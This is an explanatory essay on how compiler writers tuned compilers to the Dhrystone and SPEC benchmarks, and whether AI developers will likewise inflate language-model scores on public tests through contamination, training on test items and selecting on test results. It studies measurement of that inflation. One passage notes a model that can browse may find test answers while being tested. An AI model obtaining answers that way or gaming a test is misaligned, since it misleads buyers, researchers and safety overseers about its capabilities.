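# Compilers tuned to the Dhrystone benchmark, and whether they predict AI developers tuning models to public tests

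## Benchmarks, compilers and language models

A benchmark is a fixed, published test whose score lets people compare systems. Benchmark tuning is work aimed at raising the score on a known test, whether or not the system gets better at the tasks the test represents. The practice predates modern AI. Dhrystone, a short program first published in 1984, was used to test the speed of computers. Some compiler writers, whose programs translate source code into processor instructions, made it run 20% to 30% faster by relying on facts that were true of the test but almost never of real software. Companies that develop AI models now compete on public tests of capability, meaning what a system can do on tasks of a given kind, including new ones. If the compiler episode is a good guide, these companies will tune their models to the tests, and the scores will overstate what the models can do. It is unclear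 whether the episode is a good guide, or how large the overstatement would be.

Buyers have the most direct stake in this. According to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), AI labs promote new models with their scores on coding tests, and companies use the same scores to choose tools. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine factor in choosing a model. US federal agencies also buy models and may ask vendors for benchmark scores on a model's bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy, according to *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of a White House procurement memo.

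Researchers depend on scores at least as heavily. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how new methods gain acceptance largely by beating the best existing score on a relevant test. In 1987, a speech-transcription benchmark from the US military's research agency showed that the AI methods of the day did no better than plain statistical ones, which helped bring on a long shortage of funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the recovery to 2012, when a neural network won by a wide margin on the ImageNet image-classification benchmark.

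Safety decisions also rely on test results, though they are less closely tied to public tests. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but it was less confident than before in its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own work. Webull reported that this was because Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered gains in capability. Tuning a model to a test has the opposite effect and exaggerates progress, so any safety rule triggered by public scores would be based on exaggerated results.

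### What a benchmark is for

A phone manufacturer needs a processor that will not stall under load, but too much processing power makes the phone run hot, drain its battery and cost more than it should. Weiss (2002), in *Dhrystone Benchmark*, a white paper from a processor-testing laboratory, uses this kind of choice to explain why buyers want scores. The manufacturer cannot try every processor on software it has not yet written, so it needs a substitute for that software.

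AI benchmarks have the same structure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. Nobody needs the answers to those particular problems, which are a sample from a much larger set that could have been used. The score is useful only so far as it indicates how well the model would do on the rest of that set.

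A benchmark has to stay fixed so that scores from different years and companies can be compared, and it has to be public so that outsiders can check them. Both properties also make it easier to raise a score without improving the system. Weiss lists Dhrystone's very small size as a strength, because an engineer can master it quickly, and also as a weakness, because a compiler writer can quickly "design to a benchmark". Machine learning tests are even easier to access. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts that statistical theory prescribed keeping test questions locked away, but practitioners put them on the internet, where popular ones draw millions of downloads.

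Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, generalizes this worry: once people have a reason to push a measure up, it stops being a good measure. The law doesn't specify how quickly the measure fails or by how much, and a buyer needs to know both. There is some reason to expect AI developers to push scores up. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer playbook for it than anyone has for building meaningful tests at the frontier of AI.

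### What a compiler does

Programmers write source code in languages such as C, which people can read. A processor runs a sequence of simple instructions, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, or jumping to another place in the sequence. The compiler translates the source code into these instructions. A program can have many correct translations, and some run faster than others. "Optimising" means finding a faster one that still produces the same results.

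If a program multiplies a price by a quantity and then multiplies the same two numbers again three lines later, an optimising compiler emits instructions that do the multiplication once and keep the answer. The compiler can also leave out a calculation whose result is never used. Optimisations like these help nearly all software, and in *Dhrystone Benchmark*, Weicker (1988), who had written the test, saw no reason to forbid most of them. He wanted Dhrystone to be about as easy to optimise as a normal program.

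A speed score therefore measures a processor and a compiler together. Weiss tried several compilers on one processor design and reported that the choice of compiler sometimes made a difference of 10% to 40%. So a company that sells processors can raise its scores by changing only the compiler, and its customers will see some of that gain in their own programs.

Benchmark tuning differs from ordinary optimisation in which programs benefit. A faster routine for copying text speeds up text editors as well as the test, and Weicker defended such routines for that reason. But compilers work by matching patterns in source code, and Weiss points out that a compiler can contain a template that fits the peculiar pattern of Dhrystone and little else. The score then rises, but real programs run no faster. Weicker warned in 1989 that "the very success of a benchmark program is a danger", because people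 may tune their compilers or hardware to it, making it less useful.

### How a language model is made, and where a test can enter

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets in stages. In pretraining, the procedure adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous body of text collected by the developer. Fine-tuning does the same with a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the procedure makes the better-scoring kinds more likely. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models on public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors,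 data from users who had consented, and data it generated itself, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, whether by design or by accident. Accidental contamination happens mostly in pretraining. People copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets soon after its release, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to keep the questions out of the next web crawl. Blog posts, teaching materials and write-ups of solutions also paraphrase the content. A developer can find and delete exact matches in its data, but this search misses paraphrases, which can raise scores just as much. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite a 2023 experiment in which training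 on rephrased test questions raised the score of a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, to the level of GPT-4.

Fine-tuning is a more direct way to raise a test score, because each example has more influence on the model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes fine-tuning datasets that contain questions and answers much like a benchmark's, and cases where practitioners train on the test items themselves to raise their leaderboard rank. In reinforcement learning, a developer might build thousands of practice tasks with the format and sort of grader used in a public test, without using any of its questions. Such test-task training is not contamination and may even produce a better model, which makes it the hardest practice to judge.

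A public test can also shape a model without entering the training data. Developers produce many candidate versions of a model, score them, and keep the ones that do well. If they score with a public test, the versions they keep will suit that test, partly through merit and partly through luck. A model that can browse the web or read files may also find the answers while taking the test. Angulo and colleagues extend the term "contamination" to this last case, reasoning that the model here also gets information about the answers by a means other than the capability being tested.

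Outsiders can seldom tell which of these things happened. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that commercial developers often do not say where their training data came from. Many benchmark makers therefore keep a second, private set of questions to which developers have only restricted access. This deals with leaked questions, but Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways a model can get an undeserved score and argue that holding questions back prevents only one of them.

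Investigators have found plenty of contamination where they have been able to check for it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* reports that checks on GPT-3 in 2020 flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks, and that Meta's Llama 2 showed significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. These figures don't show how much contamination raised the models' scores, because a model might have answered many of the exposed questions correctly anyway.

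### Three claims in one prediction

The statement that AI developers will do what the compiler writers did bundles together three claims, and each can fail separately.

1. Developers direct effort at public tests.
2. Their models then score higher on those tests than the same models achieve on equivalent tasks they have not seen.
3. The excess is large, on the order of Dhrystone's 30%.

Evidence that developers aim at public tests does not show that the scores overstate what their models can do. A lab that wants a better result on a mathematics test may train on more mathematics and make its model better at mathematics generally, much as a compiler team that speeds up text copying for the sake of Dhrystone also speeds up text editors. A developer with no interest in a test may also scrape a copy of it by accident and publish a score that is too high, even though it never aimed at the test.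 And even if developers do aim at tests and their scores are too high, the excess may be only a point or two, too little to change anyone's choice of model.

### Measuring inflation

The excess, or inflation, is the part of a score that disappears on an equivalent test that nobody has tuned the system to. The best way to measure it is with a fresh copy, which is a new test written to match the old one in content and difficulty but with unseen questions. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly on a public test and 74% on a fresh copy, its inflation is 6 points.

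That definition requires the two tests to match in content and difficulty. If the same model scores 50% on a test of olympiad problems, the 30-point drop shows that olympiad problems are hard, and it would have appeared even if no developer had seen either test. Faulty questions also lower scores. When OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in July 2026, about 30% of the tasks were broken, according to Ganhotra. A low score on such a test does not prove that a high score on another test was inflated. Researchers can check whether two tests are equally hard by giving both to people, or to models trained before the old test came out. Neither group can have benefited from a leak, so if they also do worse on the new test, it is harder.

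The conditions of the test have to match too. A model's score depends on the harness, the software that sets the prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring for a test. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared launch announcements and found that Anthropic gave its Opus 5 model 26.9% on a test called AutomationBench, while Meta gave the same model 50.3%. Marie attributes gaps of that size to differences in the test version, harness, tools, budget or scoring. Someone who compared Meta's figure with the model's score on a fresh copy of the test, run under Anthropic's conditions, could wrongly conclude that training had inflated the score by more than 20 points.

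The remaining problem is chance. On a test of 100 questions, luck typically moves a score near 80% by about 4 points and the difference between scores on two such tests by about 6, so the invented gap above would mean very little. With 1,000 questions on each test, the typical swing in the difference is about 2 points, and a gap of 6 is hard to attribute to chance. Many published comparisons omit this calculation. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

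The Dhrystone figure is a ratio of speeds, while most AI scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, so comparing them requires converting the gap between a model's public and fresh scores into a ratio. The natural way is to divide the gap by the score on the fresh copy. In the invented example, that is 6 divided by 74, or about 8%. To show 30% inflation, a model that scores 74% on fresh questions would have to score 96% on the public test. A model that scores 80% on fresh questions would have to score 104%, which is impossible, so strong models cannot show inflation as large as Dhrystone's.

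## How compilers were tuned to Dhrystone

Reinhold Weicker of Siemens published Dhrystone in October 1984. It is a synthetic benchmark, a program that computes nothing useful and is designed only to resemble other software statistically. Weicker started from published counts of how often systems programs used each kind of statement, and wrote a loop of about 100 statements in similar proportions. The notes in a 1986 copy of the program, reproduced in ibm-1401.info's *Dhrystone speed test* (2015), give the mix as 53% assignments, 32% control statements (such as "if" and "while") and 15% calls to procedures (named blocks of code that other parts of a program can run). The name is a pun on Whetstone, an older benchmark that tested arithmetic on fractions, which Dhrystone's loop does not contain. A computer's score is the number of times it completes the loop per second.

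Weicker wrote the program in Ada, but industry mostly ran it in C. Weicker explains in *Understanding Variations in Dhrystone Performance* (1989) that good Ada compilers were rare, while C was spreading along with the UNIX operating system. Rick Richardson, a programmer in New Jersey, translated Dhrystone into C, posted it on the Usenet discussion network and asked readers to mail in their results. By spring 1986, the results for the current version ranged from 37 loops per second on an Apple IIe home computer to 31,250 on an IBM 3090 mainframe. In *Dhrystone (+other) Benchmark* (1985), Richardson recommended half a dozen further checks before buying a computer and wrote that Dhrystone scores alone were only "a way to win free beers" in arguments over whose machine was better.

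Vendors used Dhrystone scores to advertise their computers. They were already advertising speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, but that unit means little across different designs because one processor's instruction may do the work of several on another. Dhrystone let them compare machines by running the same program on each. By convention, the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer from 1977, was a 1-MIPS machine, and it ran 1,757 Dhrystone loops per second. Dividing any other machine's score by 1,757 gave its "Dhrystone MIPS", so a computer that ran 17,570 loops per second was rated at 10 MIPS.

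The VAX's score of 1,757 depended on the compiler as well as the machine. *MIPS Performance Brief 3.5, October 1988* (Mashey, 1988), a collection of test results from the processor company MIPS Computer Systems, attributes the score to a 1986 measurement by the firm Intergraph with an optimising compiler. Mashey's colleagues got only 1,571 from the same model of VAX under a different operating system, and dividing by that figure would raise every rating by 12%. *The Trouble with Benchmarks, Revisited*, a 1992 article by Barber, the president of a compiler company, says Intergraph used a much more basic compiler in about 1985. On either account, a vendor who divided a new score by 1,757 credited the processor with any compiler improvements made since. Barber counted 680 instructions per loop on one system with only local optimisation, and 297 with all optimisations turned on. If the instructions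 took about equally long, the extra optimisation could more than double that system's MIPS rating without any change to the hardware.

### The string trick

A string is a piece of text held in memory. C has no built-in operation for copying or comparing strings, so programs call two library functions, `strcpy` and `strcmp`. Each character occupies one byte, and a byte with the value zero, the null byte, marks the end. Nothing records the length. A general-purpose copy therefore has to move one byte at a time and check each one to see whether it was the last:

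```
i = 0
repeat
    b = source[i]
    destination[i] = b
    i = i + 1
until b is the null byte
```

Dhrystone's timed loop copies the text "DHRYSTONE PROGRAM, 2'ND STRING", which takes up 31 bytes: 30 characters and a null byte. The processor therefore runs the inner loop that copies each byte 31 times.

A 32-bit processor can move a word of four bytes as easily as a single byte, but only if the word is aligned, which means that it starts at an address divisible by four. Dhrystone satisfies every condition for using whole words. The text is a constant in the source code, so its length is fixed before the program ever runs, and typical compilers place both the constant and its destination at aligned addresses. A compiler that relies on these facts can emit this instead:

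```
for n = 0 to 7
    destination_word[n] = source_word[n]
```

Eight words hold 32 bytes, one more than the copy needs, and the spare byte normally falls in padding that the compiler leaves after the variable. The number of memory accesses drops from 62 (31 reads and 31 writes) to 16, and the 31 checks for a null byte disappear.

In an ordinary program this code would be a bug. Suppose a text editor copies a word the user has just typed. The compiler can't know how long the word will be or whether it will start at an aligned address. If the word is "cat", moving 32 bytes overwrites whatever is stored after the destination. If it has 50 characters, the copy loses the end. Reading a machine word from an unaligned address is slow on some processors, and on others it crashes the program or fetches the wrong bytes.

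Dhrystone also exaggerated the benefit of copying strings a word at a time, because its strings were far longer than usual. Mashey thought 6 characters much more typical than 30. For a 6-character string, copying by word instead of by byte reduces memory accesses from 14 to 4, a saving of 10, compared with 46 for Dhrystone's 30-character string.

Part of the problem came from translating Dhrystone into C. In Ada and Pascal, a string's maximum length is part of its declared type, so compilers for those languages could routinely generate fast copying code. On a VAX 11/785, Weicker found that string operations took 23% of the run time in C and 10% in Pascal. A C compiler that recognised the constant string was recovering speed lost in the translation, which is one reason to hesitate before calling the optimisation a cheat.

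### How much the trick could gain

Speeding up one part of a program helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, puts this into a formula. If a part takes a fraction *f* of the run time and becomes *k* times faster, then for the whole program

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

The term 1 − *f* is the share of the running time that the change does not affect, and *f*/*k* is the time the faster part now takes. For the string copy, *k* = 4 is a reasonable guess, because memory accesses fall by a factor of just under four and the null checks are removed. Weicker gives two figures for *f*, the 23% from the VAX and the 34% that MIPS had reported for its R3000 processor, which spent less of its time on procedure calls and so proportionately more on strings.

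- VAX: 1 / (0.77 + 0.23/4) = 1.21, a gain of 21%.
- R3000: 1 / (0.66 + 0.34/4) = 1.34, a gain of 34%.

Even an infinitely fast string routine could not have gained more than 30% on the VAX or 52% on the R3000.

These sums are only illustrative, because both percentages cover copying and comparison together, and the word-copying trick speeds up only the copying. A mistake of Richardson's gives a rough idea of how long the comparison took. In early 1986 he discovered that the distributed program had been missing a line for months, which had made scores about 15% too high, at least on machines with Intel's 80286 processor. Before the clock started, the missing line should have filled in one of the two strings that the timed loop compares. Those strings first differ at their twentieth character, but with one of them blank, the comparison presumably stopped almost at once. A score that is 15%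 too high corresponds to a run time about 13% too short, so comparing those 20 characters must have taken around an eighth of the run on that machine. If the comparison took a similar share on the R3000, the copy alone would account for about 21% of the run time, and the trick would gain 19% rather than 34%. However, Mashey put copying by itself at 30% to 40% of the run time in some cases, which would imply a gain of 29% to 43%.

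String routines mattered even more on some later processors. In *Benchmarking in context*, a white paper from the processor designer ARM, York (2002) reports that string and memory functions took 65% of the cycles on an ARM9E processor with plain versions of the routines, and 21% with ARM's default tools. If the rest of the program took equally long both times, it used 35 units out of 100 in the slow build, and those same 35 units were 79% of a total of about 44 in the fast build. The default tools would then have made Dhrystone 2.3 times as fast through better string and memory handling, most of which any program that copies text or data could also use.

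### Where the 30% figure comes from

The 30% figure usually cited for Dhrystone comes from *Synthetic Benchmarks*, a supplement to David Patterson and John Hennessy's computer organisation textbook. The supplement describes an unnamed C compiler that "appears to include optimizations targeted just for Dhrystone". When the user set a particular option, the compiler replaced the string copy with a loop that moved a fixed number of words, assuming that both strings were aligned. This improved the Dhrystone score by 20% to 30%, but an estimated 99.70% to 99.98% of typical string copies could not have used the optimization.

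Between 2 and 30 of every 10,000 string copies could have used the optimization, so the benefit to ordinary software would have been negligible. Assume that 30 copies in 10,000 qualify, that they take as long as any others, and that each becomes four times faster. A program that spends a generous 10% of its time copying strings then has an *f* of 0.0003 and speeds up by about 0.02%, so practically all of the 20% to 30% gain on Dhrystone was inflation.

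The figure fits the Amdahl estimates, so there is little reason to doubt that the trick could gain this much. But it measures the effect of one optimisation in one compiler. It doesn't show how many other compilers had such an option or how many published scores relied on it, and it is not an industry average. A popular online account makes a slightly stronger claim, that the trick overstates performance "sometimes by more than 30%". It cites a 2017 textbook on microcontrollers, published nearly three decades after the events.

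A different comparison happens to give a similar number. MIPS Computer Systems rated its own machines with a private collection of larger programs, including its compiler and some circuit-design software. By that standard, Mashey rated the M/120-5 at 12 MIPS, while its Dhrystone score put it at 15.6 MIPS, which is 30% higher. For the company's four other models, the Dhrystone rating was 20% to 48% higher. These gaps reflect all the ways Dhrystone differed from real software, whether or not anyone deliberately exploited them. Dhrystone was unrepresentative, and people also tuned for it, but a buyer looking only at the scores could not have separated the two effects.

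### Which string optimisations were legitimate

Weicker welcomed fast string routines and thought that compiler makers should write `strcpy` and `strcmp` by hand in assembly language, the human-readable form of a processor's own instructions. Every serious C system Weicker knew of already had such routines. The new ANSI standard for C also let compilers insert the code for these functions where they are used, which avoids the overhead of a function call. But Weicker thought a compiler should be able to use assumptions about length and alignment "if (and only if) it is safe to do so".

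Dhrystone's string copy passes this test, but its string comparison fails. In the copy, the source is a constant, and the compiler chooses where to put both the constant and the destination, so it has the information it needs. The comparison happens inside a separate function, which receives the addresses of two strings from its caller. That function is in a different file from the main loop, so a compiler that processes the files one at a time cannot determine which strings the function will receive. If the compiler assumed they were aligned, Dhrystone would still run correctly because its strings happen to be aligned, but other programs would give wrong results. Weicker allowed one exception, for a comparison routine that checks the alignment at run time and uses the faster method only when the strings are aligned.

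Users on Usenet had reported that some compilers had a "Dhrystone switch", an option that told the compiler to generate code that might not work in other programs. Weicker called such a switch "certainly inappropriate for comparisons" but could not verify the reports without access to the compilers. The option described in *Synthetic Benchmarks* may be one of these switches. It could have broken real programs if it made the compiler assume alignment for every string copy. If it acted only on constants, it was legitimate by Weicker's standard but still almost useless outside the benchmark. The published description is too short to tell which it did. The score would have been equally misleading either way, so a rule against incorrect code would not have been enough to protect buyers.

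### Code that the compiler could remove

The string copy became the best-known weakness, but compilers could also raise a Dhrystone score by leaving out "dead code", meaning calculations whose results are never used. Much of Dhrystone is dead code. Richardson wrote the original instructions for simple UNIX compilers, whose optimisers only tidied up clumsy sequences of machine code. In 1986 Richardson noted that newer optimisers also removed assignments to variables that the program never read again, and asked people to turn such optimisers off when testing. According to *Synthetic Benchmarks*, optimising compilers could easily discard 25% of the Dhrystone code.

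Killian (1987), an engineer at MIPS, blamed Dhrystone's design in a Usenet post, *Re: "Unoptimizing" Dhrystone*. The Whetstone benchmark, by then twenty years old, read input, so a compiler could not work out the answers in advance. It also printed its results, so a compiler could not discard the calculations that produced them. Dhrystone did neither, and Killian called it "a step backward in the art of benchmarking". In principle, a sufficiently clever compiler could have eliminated the entire loop, and Barber gave the theoretical minimum as zero instructions per loop.

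Dhrystone's procedure calls were also easy to optimize away. Each call takes time because the processor has to save what it was doing, jump elsewhere and return. A compiler can avoid this overhead by inlining, which means pasting the body of a procedure into the place that calls it. Inlining makes a large program longer, so compilers use it selectively. Dhrystone's procedures are so short and simple that a compiler can inline all of them with almost no increase in size.

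Dhrystone also called procedures unusually often, about once every 15 instructions on a VAX. The call-heavy real programs that Killian had studied averaged 50 instructions per call, and none went below 30. As a result, even an improvement that wasn't aimed at the benchmark could produce a misleading score. Killian described a Pascal compiler that gave 8,200 Dhrystones per second on a VAX 8600 with the standard method of calling procedures and 14,000 with a faster one, a gain of 70%. The compiler was itself a large Pascal program, and when its makers applied the faster method to it, it sped up by only 20%. Anyone who had used the Dhrystone gain to predict the compiler's new speed would have overestimated it by about 40%.

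### Version 2 and its rules

Weicker and Richardson responded in 1988 with version 2, which they revised slightly that May as version 2.1. They wanted to stop compilers from deleting the program's calculations while keeping the mix of statements almost exactly the same. The new version prints its variables at the end, so the calculations have a use. It also contains extra statements in branches that never execute. Compilers usually cannot tell this, so they have to preserve the values those branches would need. In one place, the old program multiplied two numbers and then immediately divided the product by one of them, which a clever compiler could have recognised as pointless. Weicker changed the variables so that the two operations no longer cancelled.

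Mashey's published scores for both versions on the same computer, the M/2000, allow a rough estimate of how much deleting code had raised scores. The table gives loops per second.

| Compiler setting on the MIPS M/2000 | Version 1.1 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 32,400 | 33,000 | +2% |
| Strongest setting without inlining | 42,300 | 38,800 | −8% |
| With inlining | 45,300 | 42,800 | −6% |

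Without optimisation, version 2.1 ran slightly faster than version 1.1, so it was not a harder test. With strong optimisation, it ran 8% slower. The optimiser raised the score by 31% on version 1.1 but by only 18% on version 2.1. This suggests that about 10% of the optimised score on version 1.1 came from work the compiler had skipped. This comparison resembles the fresh-copy method for AI tests, but it detects only the shortcuts that version 2 blocked. Weicker warned that compilers could still remove some statements and advised users to inspect the generated code.

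Version 2 kept the string operations the same. Weicker admitted that the string comparison ran longer than most comparisons in real programs, but left it unchanged for consistency with the original. Version 2 therefore did not prevent the trick behind the 20% to 30% gain. Anyone maintaining a benchmark faces the same choice, because a change large enough to defeat the tuning also makes old scores hard to compare with new ones.

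The new program came with ground rules. Testers had to compile its two C files separately, as programmers do with the parts of a large system. They could not inline its procedures, because the share of procedure calls was part of the design, but they could inline the string functions. They could use other optimisations if they reported them. Weicker accepted that people would try "to achieve results that look as good as possible" and saw disclosure as the practical remedy.

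No one could enforce these rules. Netlib's *PDS*, an online database of performance results, cautioned that published MIPS figures were often still based on version 1. In 1992, four years after the rules appeared, Barber described a computer vendor that had compiled version 1.1 with a compiler from Barber's company, inlined every procedure, divided the result by 1,757 and announced the number.

### Whether vendors kept to the rules

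An exchange from March 1989 shows how hard it was for outsiders to tell whether a higher score came from the processor or the software. Intel had just published a figure of 82,900 Dhrystones per second for its new i860 processor, scaled to a clock speed of 40 MHz. Robert Garner, an engineer at the computer maker Sun, pointed out that the MIPS R3000 had a very similar design, but its published score came to only 67,680 when scaled to the same clock speed. He asked where Intel had found the extra 22%. Price (1989), in *Re: i860 Dhrystones*, replied from MIPS that the R3000 could match Intel's figure with a newer compiler, inlining and string routines in assembly language. It then reached 51,800 at its normal 25 MHz, or about 82,900 at 40 MHz, so the apparent difference between the two processors could have come entirely from software.

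Price did not show that Intel had used the same methods, and described the 51,800 figure as "beyond the spirit of the benchmark". The string routines accounted for about 10% of the score, and Price believed that no one had tuned them to Dhrystone's strings. But a programmer could easily have written routines that worked correctly for every string and ran especially fast at the lengths Dhrystone uses. Such routines would not have broken the rules, at least by Weicker's test of correctness.

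The most careful check came in 2002, long after the episode that made Dhrystone notorious. Weiss reports that the certification laboratory of EEMBC, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks for the processors in devices such as phones and cars, examined scores from ARM and MIPS Technologies. The laboratory turned Weicker's rules into a checklist, inspected each company's source code and reran the benchmark. It reproduced both companies' scores exactly and found that neither had broken the rules. MIPS did have a clever routine that compared strings a word at a time while they were aligned and then a byte at a time, which is close to the exception Weicker had allowed in 1989.

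The clean result is more believable because EEMBC was promoting its own benchmarks as a replacement for Dhrystone, so its laboratory had little reason to be lenient about Dhrystone scores. However, the study covered only two companies, both of which wanted it and cooperated. The same white paper lists ways to cheat, such as quoting an old version without saying so, or building a compiler that recognises the Dhrystone source code and simply outputs the right answer. Weiss adds that "many people do exactly this", but names no one. The record contains good evidence that tuning was possible and profitable, one fairly specific report of a compiler that did it, and a lot of rumour, but it does not establish how common the practice was.

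York quotes Ian Walsh, a technical director at MIPS Technologies, who conceded that Dhrystone was not the best benchmark but thought widespread tuning had made it fair again because "everyone knows the same tricks and does the same things". If every vendor gained the same 25%, the ranking would stay the same, and a buyer who only wanted the faster of two processors would choose correctly. York replied that vendors did not all apply the tricks. In ARM's own tests on a single processor and compiler, scores varied threefold depending on which optimisations the testers combined, and the highest-scoring combinations included two that Weicker's rules prohibit. With a range that wide, small differences in which optimisations each company was willing to use could easily reverse a ranking.

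In an earlier defence of optimising for the benchmark, Ehud Reiter, then at Harvard, argued on Usenet in July 1988 that Dhrystone's main value was in giving designers some slightly representative code to work with, since no single number could predict how widely differing programs would perform. Reiter did not mind if a good score required optimisations irrelevant to real applications, because "it doesn't do any harm to include rarely-used optimizations in a compiler". Bays (1988) replied in *Re: Dhrystone 2.1* from Intergraph, the company behind the figure of 1,757. Bays agreed that a compiler should have as many optimisations as possible, but said that each one makes compilation slower even when it finds nothing to improve. Some also increase a program's size, or speed up Dhrystone while slowing other software down. Bays added that the more people treated Dhrystone as a single figure of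 merit, the more tempted compiler writers would be to work on it instead of improving ordinary programs.

Reiter was right about the people who use the compiler, since a string copy that applies to 2 cases in 10,000 leaves their programs as they were. But the option can harm people who choose a computer by its score. If two machines are equally fast and only one vendor's compiler has the option, their ratings might be 10 and 12.5 MIPS, and a customer who pays extra for the second machine gets nothing for the money. Barber, who sold optimising compilers and so had an interest in defending them, blamed the way vendors presented the score as a property of the hardware. In Barber's account, Dhrystone responded so strongly to ordinary, widely useful optimisations that its score mostly measured the optimiser.

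Dhrystone remained popular despite this criticism. Weicker later helped run SPEC, which builds benchmarks from real programs, and by 1999 he was saying that Dhrystone could no longer be considered useful for modern processors. In *EEMBC's Dhrystone Killer*, Halfhill (2009) still described it as the most widely quoted measure of microprocessor performance, largely because it was free, easy to run and produced a single number.

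## Compiler tuning after Dhrystone: the SPEC tests

In the late 1980s a few people from the workstation industry founded SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, to replace the MIPS ratings that vendors derived from tests such as Dhrystone. Case wrote in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (Microprocessor Report, September 1992) that the problem with those ratings was that nobody properly standardised or controlled the programs behind them. SPEC chose ten programs, most of which people used in their daily work, and wrote rules for running them. Compiler writers tuned for SPEC's programs as well, and twice, about three decades apart, they raised a score so far that SPEC intervened.

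### Ten programs and one score

SPEC released its first suite, now known as SPEC89, in October 1989. Four of its ten programs, including a C compiler, worked mainly with whole numbers. The other six did mostly floating-point arithmetic, meaning calculations with fractions. For each program, the tester divided a VAX 11/780's running time by the new machine's. A machine that took 10 seconds where the VAX took 300 got a ratio of 30. The overall score, called the SPECmark, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios, which is the tenth root of their product.

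If one program becomes *k* times faster and the other nine stay the same, a geometric mean of ten rises by a factor of

*k*^(1/10)

Doubling the speed of any one program therefore raises the score by 7%. This makes a suite much harder to inflate than a single test. To match Dhrystone's 30% through one program, a compiler writer would have to make that program almost 14 times faster.

SPEC also made vendors show how they got their scores. *Cache Performance of the SPEC92 Benchmark Suite*, by Gee, Hill and colleagues, says vendors had to publish details including the compiler version, the operating system, the machine's characteristics and any changes to the source code. SPEC's later rules for CPU2017, the suite at the centre of the Intel case below, go further. They bar compiler options that refer to a benchmark's files or routines by name (SPEC, 2020). Testers must explain their options well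 enough for a technical reader to judge whether to try them, and other people must be able to buy the same components and reproduce the result. SPEC's tools also check each program's output, so a compiler cannot simply discard the calculations, as it could in the first version of Dhrystone.

### matrix300 and cache blocking

Matrix300, by far the simplest of the ten original programs, only multiplied matrices (tables of numbers) with 300 rows and 300 columns. It spent 99% of its time in a single line of code, according to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, another supplement to Patterson and Hennessy's textbook. Several companies bought or developed compiler technology to speed up that line, and with it the whole program.

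The technique they used, cache blocking, reduces the time a processor spends waiting for data. A cache is a small memory next to the processor that holds recently used data. Fetching a number from main memory takes many times longer than fetching it from the cache. When the cache is full, new data replaces old data.

Each entry in the product of two 300-by-300 matrices comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The processor multiplies 300 pairs of numbers and adds up the results. The product has 90,000 entries, so it takes 27 million multiplications. Suppose the program computes the product row by row on a machine with a 64-kilobyte cache. Each row of the product requires every number in the second matrix, which takes up 720,000 bytes at eight bytes per number. By the time the processor finishes a row, the start of the second matrix is no longer in the cache, so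 it has to fetch the whole matrix again for the next row. Over 300 rows, that adds up to 27 million fetches.

A blocking compiler changes the order of the work. It divides each matrix into squares of, say, 50 by 50 numbers. A square takes up 20,000 bytes, so one from each matrix and one from the product fit in the cache together. The processor does every multiplication that involves those two input squares before it moves on to another pair. There are 216 pairs, so it fetches 540,000 numbers from the second matrix instead of 27 million, which is 50 times fewer. The number of multiplications does not change. (An exercise in the textbook supplement credits blocking with reducing the number of instructions, but the saving comes from memory accesses.)

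Blocking is also useful outside the test, because plenty of scientific and engineering software multiplies large matrices. Case called it "legitimate and beneficial in many environments". But on matrix300 it could improve the ratio by a factor of five or more, usually through KAP, a Kuck & Associates program that restructured Fortran code before compilation. A fivefold gain on this one program raised the SPECmark by about 17%, because five to the power 1/10 is about 1.17.

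IBM's Powerstation 550 gained even more. With an enhanced compiler, it ran matrix300 over nine times faster than with the standard one, and 729.8 times faster than the VAX. On the other programs, its speed ratios to the VAX ranged from just over 30 to just over 140. The enhanced compiler made essentially no difference to eight of the ten programs. The ninefold gain alone would have raised the SPECmark by about 25%. An ordinary average would have exaggerated the improvement much more. For example, it would have gone up by 81% if all ten ratios had started at 80 and one had risen to 730.

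SPEC89 had only six floating-point programs, so matrix300 counted for more in the separate floating-point score that SPEC introduced in December 1991. A fivefold gain on one of the six programs raises the geometric mean by 31%, and a ninefold gain raises it by 44%.

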